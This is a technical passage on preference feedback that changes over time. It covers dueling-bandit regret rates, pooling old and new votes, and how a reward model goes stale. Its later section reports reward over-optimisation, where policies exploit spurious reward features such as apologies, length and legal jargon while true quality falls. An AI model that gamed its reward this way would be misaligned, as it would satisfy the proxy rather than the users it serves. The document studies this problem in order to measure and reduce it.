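Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let two copies of a bandit algorithm play against each other. Each copy chooses one of the two answers and earns a reward if its answer wins. After every vote, each copy also gives every option a small share of the total weight, so that no option sinks too low to recover. For S stable periods and K options, they proved these rates, ignoring logarithmic factors:

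| Situation | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|
| Jumps, with S known | √(SKT) |
| Jumps, with S unknown | S√(KT) |
| Gradual drift with a known total V | (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

No algorithm can improve on the first and third rates, which are the same as those for absolute votes. With three styles, 100,000 rounds and five stable periods, the first two rates come to about 1,200 and 2,700, so not knowing S more than doubles the bound.

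A general rise in users' standards doesn't change which style is best, but it will still make a detector that tracks thumbs-up votes restart. A detector that uses comparisons won't restart, because the rise affects both responses and cancels out.

### Reacting only to changes that matter

Even with comparisons, many changes in preferences make no difference to what the chatbot should do. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with three options. In every round, the first has a 55% chance of beating each of the others. The second always beats the third in odd rounds and always loses to it in even ones. The first option therefore remains the best even though preferences change every round.

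The ANACONDA algorithm's regret depends only on how often the winner changes, and the algorithm doesn't need that number as an input. It keeps a set of good options and compares random pairs from it. It drops an option when some rival has beaten it over a period by more than chance would explain. At random times it brings the dropped options back for a while, which is another form of forced exploration. It restarts when no good options are left.

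Some changes of winner don't matter either, because the new winner may be only slightly better or may lead only briefly. Suk and Kpotufe introduced the idea of a significant shift for ordinary bandits in 2022. In the duelling version, an option a has significant regret between rounds s₁ and s₂ if

$$\sum_{s=s_1}^{s_2}\big(P_s(a^*_s,a)-\tfrac12\big)\;\ge\;\sqrt{K(s_2-s_1)}$$

A significant shift happens once every option has had significant regret at some time since the last such shift. Until then, at least one option is still safe, and the algorithm can keep using it. With three styles as the options, a style that loses to the winner 55% to 45% becomes unsafe after about 1,200 rounds, and one that loses 70% to 30% becomes unsafe after 75.

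Ideally, an algorithm's regret would depend only on the number of these shifts. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, proved that a Condorcet winner in every round isn't enough to make this possible. Their proof uses three options and two sets of preferences:

| | Option 1 against 2 | Option 2 against 3 | Option 1 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
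| First set | 1 wins slightly more than half | 2 wins slightly more than half | 1 always wins |
| Second set | 2 wins slightly more than half | 3 wins slightly more than half | 3 always wins |

A coin toss decides which set applies in each round. Option 2 is safe because it never loses to the winner by more than a tiny margin, while options 1 and 3 are each the worst possible choice half the time. But the algorithm doesn't see the coin, and the votes on every pair it shows split evenly on average. The votes would look the same if options 1 and 2 swapped roles, so the algorithm can't learn from them which option is safe. Any algorithm must therefore lose at least T/8 over T rounds in some version of this setup, or 12,500 over 100,000 rounds, even though no significant shift happens.

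Two conditions on the preferences rule out such cases. Suppose the options have a clear order in every round, with i above j and j above k. Strong stochastic transitivity requires i's margin over k to be at least as large as both i's margin over j and j's margin over k. The stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no larger than the sum of those two margins. The example violates the triangle inequality, since two tiny margins can't add up to the margin of a certain win. Suk and Agarwal give another example that violates only strong stochastic transitivity. When both conditions hold, their algorithm achieves a regret of order √(KL̃T), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the number of significant shifts L̃.

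The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. A larger gap in reward always means a larger margin, and the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so the margin for two gaps combined is never more than the sum of their separate margins. A developer who trains a reward model with Bradley–Terry therefore already makes the assumptions the theorem requires. However, the guarantee is weak at ordinary scales. It multiplies the rate by log³ T, which is about 1,500 for 100,000 rounds, and by a further constant. Unless that constant is very small, the bound is larger than the worst possible regret.

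The structure can also fail when a stream mixes votes from different users, even if each user is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three styles chatty > detailed > brief, another third detailed > brief > chatty, and the rest brief > chatty > detailed. If they vote by these rankings, chatty beats detailed, detailed beats brief, and brief beats chatty, each by two to one. No style beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the regret in these theorems is undefined because it is measured against that winner. Recording each voter's group would restore a clear order within each group, but a detector would then need enough votes from every group to work.

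## Whether feedback from different periods can be pooled

When a detector flags a change in approval, the team has to decide what to do with the votes from before the change. Deleting them could waste years of feedback. But if the team pools them with the new votes, fitting one model to all of them as if they came from a single period, the model could learn tastes that users no longer have.

Pooling feedback from different periods is safe if today's users would judge the old answers as the old voters did. If they wouldn't, the team can sometimes correct the old votes using recorded user groups or reference items, which are unchanging answers that people judge again in every period. Old votes it can't correct may still deserve a small weight. Comparison labels are usually safer to pool than absolute labels, because a change in users' overall standard affects both answers in a comparison equally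 and cancels out.

### When a pooled estimate is unbiased

For a given answer to a given prompt, let p_now be the share of today's users who approve of the answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out the simplest case, in which the voters are an independent random sample of the people whose opinion matters. The share of approving votes is then unbiased (right on average), and its random error shrinks as votes accumulate.

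An archive rarely resembles a random sample of today's users. If period t supplies a share w_t of the pooled votes, and voters in that period approve at a rate p_t, the bias of the pooled rate is

$$\sum_t w_t\,(p_t-p_{\text{now}})$$

Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't reduce it. The bias disappears if p_t equals p_now in every period, or if drifts in opposite directions happen to cancel. Four conditions together make the rates equal:

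| Condition | What the pooled rate measures if the condition fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Voters have the same mix as today's users | The opinion of the average voter over the whole archive | Reweight the votes by group |
| Each kind of user judges the answer as they would today | A blend of old and current verdicts | Correct for the period, or give old votes less weight |
| The decision to vote doesn't depend on the verdict | The opinion of people who bother to vote | Weight each vote by the chance of voting |
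| One name always refers to the same answer | An average over different answers | Record the exact answer and model version |

Several conditions for pooling feedback can fail at once. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, point out that people differ and that each person's judgement shifts with experience, so preference data mix many changing sets of tastes.

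The table omits changes in the mix of prompts because the formula applies to one prompt at a time, and the old votes on each prompt stay accurate when the mix changes.

A developer who only needs to rank answers can accept a weaker condition, that the bias is the same for every answer. This requires approval of every answer to drift by the same amount, and every answer to get the same share of its votes from each period. The second requirement fails whenever a new model replaces an old one.

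### A changing mix of users

Suppose that in both years students prefer a chatty answer to a brief one 80% of the time, and office workers prefer it 30% of the time. Last year students cast 80% of the votes. This year they cast 30%, which matches their share of all users.

| | Students' share of votes | Share preferring the chatty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80% | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% |
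| This year | 30% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45% |
| Both years, pooled equally | 55% | 57.5% |

Most of today's users prefer the brief answer, but the pooled votes favour the chatty one. With 10,000 votes from each year, the typical random error is only 0.35 percentage points, so this misleading lead looks conclusive. If the mix of users stays as it is now, the team needs four times as many new votes as old ones before the chatty answer's pooled share falls to 50%.

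Training on the pooled votes then exaggerates the mistake. With β = 0.5 and both answers equally likely before training, the policy would give the chatty answer 65% of the time, compared with 40% if it were trained on this year's votes alone.

If the team has recorded which voters are students, it can reweight the pool as in the earlier example with hobbyists and professionals. Each vote's weight is its group's share of today's users divided by that group's share of the pooled votes. This gives 0.30/0.55, or 0.55, for students and 0.70/0.45, or 1.56, for office workers. The pooled share then becomes 45%, which is the correct value. Including the old votes also reduces the typical random error from 0.50 points with this year's votes alone to 0.36.

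Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this kind of reweighting on labels for offensive tweets. They took 3,000 tweets with 12 judgements each and simulated two equally common types of people, one more lenient and one stricter than the original judges. In one training set, each tweet had six judgements from lenient people and three from strict ones. Their method, PAIR, duplicated each strict judgement so that both types counted equally.

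Without the repetition, the trained model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive got worse as the difference between the two types grew. Repetition made the estimates about as good as those from a representative set. The model's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no labels, hardly differed between the training sets, so a team checking only that score could have missed the problem. The method didn't help with hate speech labels across all tweets, perhaps because only about 17% of the judgements were positive, but it did help with tweets on which the original judges were almost evenly split.

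The simulation held each user type's standards fixed, but real users' standards may change. Suppose the students' preference for the chatty answer fell to 60% this year. The correct share would be 39%, but the reweighted pool would give 43%, because most of the students' votes come from last year.

Reweighting also requires knowing each group's current share of all users, not just of voters, and having some old votes from every group. If no office workers had voted last year, no weight could make last year's votes represent them.

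Many archives don't record groups. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that HelpSteer2, a public feedback data set, provides only combined scores without annotator identities. Jha compared paid crowdworkers with screened experts on the same pairs of answers, and recommends keeping each annotator's labels. On 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' labels still ranked the six models in the same order, so a stable leaderboard doesn't prove that two sets of labels agree.

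But chance could explain disagreement on that scale. If every crowdworker and expert chose the same answer 80% of the time, two unanimous pairs of annotators would still contradict each other 11% of the time. A team that changes its annotators needs to know how often people from the same pool disagree before it blames the change.

### What a Bradley–Terry model learns when groups and dates are missing

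With two answers, a pooled Bradley–Terry model reproduces the pooled majority, but with more answers the result can be less intuitive. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects the votes but is missing from the model's inputs. Their examples include who made the comparison and in which month. They proved that if all pairs of answers are compared equally often and data is unlimited, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average chance of beating the others.

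Suppose 55% of the voters in an archive rank three styles, from best to worst, as chatty, detailed, brief, and the other 45% rank them as detailed, brief, chatty. The chatty style wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. The detailed style wins 45% of its comparisons with the chatty style and all of its comparisons with the brief one, for an average of 72.5%. The pooled model therefore scores the detailed style highest, although most voters prefer the chatty one. Adding or removing the brief style can change the winner, so the ranking depends partly on which answers are in the archive.

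Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The distributions became wide where the two goals conflicted. The same method could flag answers that raters judged differently in two periods, but a wide distribution wouldn't show which judgment is current. If the archive has dates, comparing the periods directly is simpler.

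### A rising standard

Now suppose the mix of users stays the same but everyone becomes harder to please. Last year, 70% of users gave the old answer style a thumbs-up. This year the company introduced a better style, which 65% approve of. If the old style were still in use, only 55% would approve of it.

| | Approval last year | Approval this year |
|---|---|---|
| Old style | 70% | 55%, but nobody sees it |
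| New style | Not yet available | 65% |

The pooled votes put the old style ahead by 5 points, although today's users would prefer the new one by 10. A reward model trained on the full text of the answers has the same error. The date is not among its inputs, so it attributes the higher approval to whatever distinguishes the old answers, such as their length or tone. Showing the old style again would help, but the ranking would become correct only once this year's votes on that style numbered more than half of last year's.

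Comparisons within one period avoid the problem. With the earlier formula for a thumbs-up, σ(q − b), the figures above imply that users' bar b rose by 0.65 and the new style is better by 0.42. A user who sees both styles on the same day therefore picks the new one with probability σ(0.42), or 60%.

Chatbot companies can collect such comparisons from ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows someone two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The paper proposes generating the two answers with different models. If one is last year's model, users compare the old answers directly with the new. The paper also notes that users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently. Random guesses don't reverse the result, though. If a fifth of users guess, the new style's share falls from 60% to 58%.

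Comparisons from different years can rank styles that users never saw together. If the old style won half its contests against a third style last year, and the new style wins 60% against that same style this year, a Bradley–Terry model puts the new style ahead. This ranking is valid only if the third style and users' relative tastes stay the same. Relative tastes held steady on average on Chatbot Arena in 2024, but a new taste for brevity, for example, would make the ranking invalid.

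### Correcting old votes with reference items

If the archive contains only thumbs-up votes, reference items can show how far the bar has moved. The correction assumes that an answer i in period t has an approval rate p_it with

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}}=q_i-b_t$$

where q_i is the answer's quality and b_t, the period effect, is the bar that all answers share. The team can then follow these steps:

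1. Save a set of answers from last year and show them again this year to a random sample of users.
2. Compare the reference answers' approval rates in the two years to estimate the change in b.
3. Subtract that change from the log-odds (the left side of the equation) of every other answer from last year.
4. Repeat the estimate with each reference answer left out, and check that it correctly predicts the missing answer's approval this year.

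Suppose approval of a reference answer falls from 60% to 44%. Its log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.24, a drop of 0.65. Subtracting 0.65 from the old style's log-odds of 0.85 gives 0.20, or an approval rate of 55%, so the new style, at 65%, now correctly ranks ahead.

Chen and colleagues corrected the Arena votes for drift by subtracting percentage points. A team could subtract log-odds instead. The two methods nearly agree for an answer with middling approval, where subtracting 16 points lowers 70% to 54%. But an answer with 95% approval falls to 79% if the team subtracts points and to 91% if it subtracts log-odds, so the reference set should include both excellent and poor answers to show which method fits. On Arena, rejections rose by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of model pairs and by 1.75 for the strongest third, which supports subtracting points there. However, the two groups'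 average rejection rates, 20% and 15%, were too similar for this to be a strong test.

The correction also has random error. If the reference answers get 1,000 votes in each year, the estimated change in approval is typically off by 2.2 points, compared with 0.7 points for 10,000 votes. The same error affects every old answer, so it barely changes their order but can place all of them too high or too low relative to the new ones. Spreading the reference votes over many weeks keeps one unusual week from distorting the whole archive.

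To train a reward model on the corrected votes, a developer can predict thumbs-ups with σ(r(x, y) − b_t), fix each b_t at the value from the reference items, and use r alone as the score. Fitting b_t to ordinary votes is riskier because an answer's style often indicates when it was written. Part of the change in the bar could then be fitted as an effect of style, which is the mistake the correction should prevent.

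The developer may want to keep some changes in the standard for approval in the reported results. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing two approval rates, one by a fixed standard and one by the current standard, because a rise in users' needs is information about how satisfied they are.

### When the version changes with the period

Without any overlap between the old and new styles, the correction is impossible. Last year's votes reveal only that q_old − b₁ is 0.85, and this year's only that q_new − b₂ is 0.62. Subtracting one from the other gives

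$$q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{old}}=-0.23+(b_2-b_1)$$

The old style is better if the bar didn't move, but the new style is better if the bar rose by 0.65. Both explanations predict the same votes, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't help, because raising q_new and b₂ by the same amount changes nothing the team can observe. A company that replaces its whole model on release day and keeps no reference items therefore can't tell from thumbs-ups alone whether the new model is an improvement.

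Rejections on Arena rose by about 0.4 points a week. If the bar moves that slowly elsewhere, comparing the week before a release with the week after would involve little drift. But users may react to the novelty of a release, and chaining such comparisons over five releases would add up five sets of errors. It is better to keep the old model available to a small random share of users for a few weeks, because both models then face the same bar.

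### When only some users vote

Pooled feedback can mislead even if nobody's opinion has changed, because so few chatbot users vote. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study an extreme case, in which the log records only positive actions such as copying an answer. A copy appears only if the user both likes the answer and decides to copy it. When no action is recorded, the user may have disliked the answer, or may have liked it and moved on.

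Suppose users like 80% of both factual and conversational answers, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational answers they like. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%. A reward model that treats uncopied answers as disliked would learn that factual answers are ten times as likely to please. If a more visible copy button then doubles the copy rate for conversational answers, pooling the two periods would also make the newer conversational answers look better than the older ones.

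The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each vote by the chance that the user would cast it, called the propensity. For N answers shown, the estimated approval rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,v_i=1}\frac{\ell_i}{e_i}$$

where v_i is 1 if answer i drew a vote, ℓ_i is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and e_i is the propensity. In an earlier example, an answer pleased 80% of users, but only 2% of the pleased and 6% of the displeased voted. If 100,000 people see the answer, 1,600 vote up and 1,200 vote down, so the recorded approval rate is 57%. Dividing the 1,600 thumbs-ups by 0.02 gives 80,000 pleased users out of 100,000, which is the correct 80%. In a pool, each vote needs the propensity from its own period.

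But the team can't work out these propensities from the votes alone. If only 57% of users were pleased and everyone voted 2.8% of the time, the log would contain the same 1,600 thumbs-ups and 1,200 thumbs-downs. To tell the two cases apart, the team could ask a random sample of users whether they were pleased and make sure that nearly all of them reply. If voting depends only on recorded facts such as the topic or subscription plan, the team can instead estimate the propensities by dividing the number of votes in each category by the number of answers, provided it also logged the answers that drew no vote.

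Even with the right propensities, rare voters make the estimate noisy. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that small propensities create large weights that can dominate the result. Suppose 90,000 answers go to people who vote 2% of the time and 10,000 go to people who vote 0.1% of the time. The first group casts 1,800 votes and the second casts 10. After weighting, those 10 votes make up a tenth of the estimate and contribute more random error than the other 1,800 combined.

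Wang and colleagues compared several corrections on three data sets of explicit ratings. They hid some of the positive ratings to imitate silent users, trained reward models on what remained, and tested them against the full ratings. The figures are R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the model explains:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
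| Inverse-propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The doubly robust method combines propensity weights with predictions of the missing verdicts. In this test, both this method and plain propensity weighting still counted missing verdicts as dislikes, and Wang and colleagues blame this for the poor results. On HelpSteer, plain weighting did worse than no correction.

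ImplicitRM, their own method, estimates both the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that the user acts. It treats each silent case as partly a like and partly a dislike. They prove that this is unbiased if both estimates are right, but the log determines only the product of the two chances. If 80% of users like an answer and half of those copy it, the log looks the same as if half of users like it and 80% of those copy it. The method therefore has to rely on the structure of its models to separate the two chances, and the good results on simulated silence may not carry over to real users.

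On UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and treating silence as dislike shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of satisfied users who acted rose from 10% to 90%. For chatbots, that share is near 10% or lower.

### How much weight biased old votes deserve

Suppose the team has made every correction it can and the old votes are still off by some amount Δ. Let n be the number of new votes, m the number of old ones, and s² the variance of a single vote. The team can mix the two averages, giving weight w to the old one and 1 − w to the new one. The expected squared error of the mixture is

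$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}+w^2\left(\frac{s^2}{m}+\Delta^2\right)$$

The first term is the random error of the new votes. The second is the random error of the old votes plus the square of their bias. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

$$w=\frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n+s^2/m+\Delta^2}$$

In *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026) derive the same weight for companies that want to reuse old product experiments. They prove that old data given this weight reduce the expected squared error for any finite, known bias.

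For 500 new votes, 10,000 old votes and s² = 0.24, which corresponds to an approval rate of 60%, the new votes alone have a typical error of 2.2 points. The mixtures compare as follows:

| Drift of the old votes | Best weight on the old average | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error with plain pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95.2% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1 point | 79.5% | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
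| 2 points | 53.1% | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 points | 22.8% | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 8 points | 7.0% | 2.1 points | 7.6 points |

Plain pooling always gives the old average a weight of 95.2%, because 10,000 of the 10,500 votes are old. That weight is best only if there is no drift.

The usefulness of the archive can also be expressed as a number of new votes. With the best weight, old votes improve the estimate as much as

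$$\frac{s^2}{s^2/m+\Delta^2}$$

extra new ones. The 10,000 old votes are worth about 1,900 new votes if they are off by 1 point, but only 37 if they are off by 8. A bigger archive hardly helps in the second case, because even an infinite number of votes with an 8-point bias would be worth only 38 new ones.

The best weight for the old average also falls as new votes arrive. With a drift of 1 point, it is about 80% when there are 500 new votes, but only 16% when there are 10,000. A team that sets the weight only once will eventually rely too much on old votes.

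### When nobody knows the drift

In practice, the team has to estimate Δ from the difference between the old and new averages. That difference contains the random errors of both, so estimating the drift is at least as hard as estimating today's approval rate from the new votes alone, as *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) points out. With the numbers above, the difference has a typical random error of 2.2 points, so a measured drift of 3 points could easily come from a true drift of 1 or 5.

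Plain pooling beats using the new votes alone only if

$$|\Delta|<\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s^2}{m}}$$

The right side is the typical random error in the measured difference, so plain pooling helps only when the drift is too small to measure reliably.

A common rule is to pool votes from two periods if a test finds no difference between them. When there are few new votes, such a result is weak evidence that the periods are alike. With 500 new votes, a test at the usual 5% level finds a difference only when the measured difference exceeds 4.4 points, so it misses a true drift of 4 points 57% of the time. The team then pools the votes, even though plain pooling at that drift has a typical error of 3.8 points, compared with 2.2 points for the new votes alone.

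Oberst and colleagues compared this rule with several others, including one that puts the measured difference straight into the weight formula. No rule for a single quantity can beat using the new data alone at every possible drift without further assumptions. In a simulation with old and new samples of equal size, putting the measured difference into the formula helped until the bias reached about twice the standard error of the new average. For most of the rules, losses were largest when the bias was three to five times that standard error, which is large enough to do harm but still hard to detect. Much larger drift did less damage because most of the rules detected it and gave the old data little or no weight.

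With more than two periods, choosing how far back to go involves the same tradeoff between noise and lag as choosing the length of a sliding window. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error from using the latest r observations into a random part that shrinks like 1/√r and the largest drift within that window. Suppose a team gets 500 votes a month and approval moves by a quarter of a point a month. The two parts add up to 2.2 points for one month of votes, 1.8 for three months and 2.0 for five, so three months is a reasonable choice. The paper's algorithm chooses a window without knowing the drift, and its error stays within a constant factor of the smallest such sum. Because of that constant, it can still do worse than using the newest data alone, which is consistent with the result of Oberst and colleagues.

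A team with votes on many answers can estimate the drift more reliably by combining them. The average change across all answers in both periods estimates the shared period effect, which the team can subtract from the old votes. What remains is the drift specific to each answer. Its typical squared size is roughly

$$\Delta^2\approx\text{average of (old rate}-\text{new rate)}^2-\frac{s^2}{n}-\frac{s^2}{m}$$

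where the old rates already include the correction. If the remaining differences have a typical size of 3 points, about 2 of those points are real drift and the rest is random error, so with 500 new and 10,000 old votes per answer the old averages deserve a weight of about 53%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage in sharing information across old experiments. Fitting a separate weight to each experiment allowed opposite biases to cancel, but it also fitted the random errors in the estimated biases. A version that restricted the individual weights was less prone to this. When the bias may be large, they propose using old data only if a test shows that the bias is small, rather than using it unless a test detects bias. With 500 new votes on a single answer, such a test could never show that the drift is below 2 points, because the measured difference is too noisy. The test becomes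 practical only with many more new votes or many answers that share the same drift.

They also warn that older experiments may have both the largest samples and the largest biases, because products and users have changed since. The same is likely true of votes on an answer style that was popular for years before a company retired it. A single estimate of Δ for the whole archive would then give too much weight to the oldest votes, so the team should estimate the drift separately for each period.

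## What a stale reward model gets wrong

A reward model can become inaccurate after its last training vote because users begin to judge the same answers differently, or because the policy begins to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Either change makes the reward model stale, but the two cause different scoring errors and need different remedies.

### When the users have moved

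If users have become harder to please in general, the reward model predicts too much approval for every answer. This does little harm in training as long as the error is the same for all answers, because the ideal policy depends only on the differences between rewards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. A constant error doesn't change which answer scores highest.

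The error does matter when someone compares scores with a fixed number. In an earlier example, users' bar rose by 0.65 and approval of one answer fell from 70% to 55%. The stale model still predicts 70%, so a developer who reuses every answer with a predicted approval of at least 60% would still accept that one. If the score is a probability, the size of the error also varies between answers. The same rise in the bar lowers 95% approval only to 91%, so the true gap between the two answers grows from 25 points to 36, while the stale model still predicts 25.

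A change in users' taste does more damage because it can reverse the order of their preferences. The stale model then overrates answers with qualities users have tired of and underrates answers with qualities they now want. The overrated answers are easy to find in the logs because the policy gives them often, but the underrated ones rarely appear.

The closest measurement of this kind of staleness comes from research outside chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each over up to two weeks. When a choice was repeated, they changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on how difficult the choice was.

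The researchers then trained a small Bradley–Terry model on one session of each person's choices and tested it on the later ones. For the 153 participants whose choices were least consistent, the model's error rate rose with the number of choices made since training. The rise was significant for three of the four training sessions and just short of significance for the other. It was smaller among the other participants. The researchers used the same sessions to pick out the inconsistent group, which partly explains the group's high error rate but not its steady increase. The study covers days, so it can't show how quickly a reward model ages over a year.

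### When the policy has moved

Training pushes the policy towards answers with high scores, including some that score high only because the reward model overrates them. The errors that matter are therefore mostly overestimates near the top of the scale. One reason for this, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that the reward model learned from the initial model's answers, few of which deserved a high score.

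*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that has three possible answers to a prompt and starts out giving them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. Suppose the answers please 70%, 50% and 30% of users, and the spurious feature, perhaps a gushing farewell, has values of 0.2, 0.1 and 1. The rewards are then 0.50, 0.34 and 0.58. Before training, the reward has a correlation of 0.78 with users' approval and looks useful. As the developer lowers β, the price of moving away from the starting policy, this happens:

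| β | Share of the rare answer | Average reward | Users' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.42 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.46 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.48 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.51 | 63% |
| 0.02 | 69% | 0.56 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.58 | 30% |

Mild training helps because it replaces the 50% answer with the 70% one, but strong training replaces both with the answer users like least. The average reward rises throughout.

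Researchers call the harmful stage over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which raising the proxy reward, here the reward model's score, lowers the true reward. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

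*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents over-optimisation in the training logs of a legal reasoning model. Between training steps 15 and 45, the model's average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33%. During training, the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero. By the end, the model's answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 test questions had fallen by 43 points.

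The feature that a reward model overrates can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. In the writing experiments of *EvoRS* (2026), tricks for earning reward became more common as the policy changed and the reward system stayed fixed.

A policy can also change without making its reward model inaccurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 answers from each training run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The runs were short and used questions with known answers, but the result still shows that a team should measure the error on current answers instead of assuming it.

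*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy judges lose when newer models write the answers. The judges were language models trained, mostly on olympiad-style maths problems, to pick the correct one of two answers. The older models that wrote the answers solved 17 to 26% of these problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50%. Every judge trained on the older models' answers was less accurate on the newer models' answers.

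Part of that loss could arise because stronger models make subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to spot. A fairer comparison tests two judges on the same new answers. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did up to 7.6 percentage points better than judges trained on the older models' answers. Since an answer key determined which answer was right, a change in users can't explain the difference.

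### Why more of the same data does not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training. Write π₁ for the policy that wrote the answers in the archive and π_i for the current policy. Let L_π(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry penalty, on pairs of answers from policy π, of a reward model with parameters θ. The argument has four steps:

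1. With unlimited votes on the archive, training finds the parameters θ° that minimise the penalty on answers from π₁.
2. To improve π_i, the developer needs the parameters θ* that minimise the penalty on answers from π_i, because the reward model now has to score those.
3. By the definition of θ*,

$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides generally differ once the policy has changed.

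4. Updates based on θ° can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction, and training can end at a worse policy than θ* would have led to.

The argument holds only if the reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgement exactly. Otherwise, the same parameters would be best for every policy.

Suppose that answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words have true rewards of 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0, but the reward model can only add a fixed amount for each extra 100 words. The archive contains comparisons of 100-word answers with 200-word ones, and users pick the longer one 68% of the time. The reward model correctly learns to add 0.75 per 100 words. Training then makes the answers longer, until the reward model is comparing 400 words with 500. It predicts that 68% of users will prefer the longer answer, when 68% prefer the shorter one. Another million votes on short answers would not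 correct this error, because they would only confirm the estimate of 0.75.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

A team could collect new votes on the current policy's answers. In simulations by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, over-optimisation tended to shrink when they repeated this several times. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old votes, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is more likely to write. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r to prompt x, the weight is

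$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

The full ratio also includes the probability that people prefer y_c to y_r, once for each policy. These two probabilities cancel only if people judge the pair as they did before. The method therefore corrects for changes in the policy but not for changes in users' preferences, and if those preferences had changed, it would reproduce the old ones.

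In the length example, suppose 9,900 of 10,000 old comparisons concern short answers and 100 concern long ones, while 80% of the current policy's comparisons are long. Each long comparison then gets a weight of 80 and each short one a weight of 0.2. These weights match the current policy's mix of lengths, but the estimate rests mainly on 100 comparisons, and all 10,000 are equivalent to only about 156 equally weighted ones.

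The theory has the same limitation. With N comparisons, the reward model's penalty on the current policy's answers exceeds the best achievable one, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

W is the largest weight, C is the largest penalty for a single pair, and 𝔑_N is a measure of the reward model's flexibility that shrinks as N grows. The whole bound goes to zero with unlimited data, which isn't true without the weights. But if W is 80, the second term needs 6,400 times as many comparisons to be as small as it would be with equal weights.

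Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the researchers worked in stages. In each stage, they trained the policy on 100,000 samples, recalculated the weights, and refitted the reward model to the same votes. They also made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate near that policy.

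They tested this with a gold reward model as the judge. The figures show how often it preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer:

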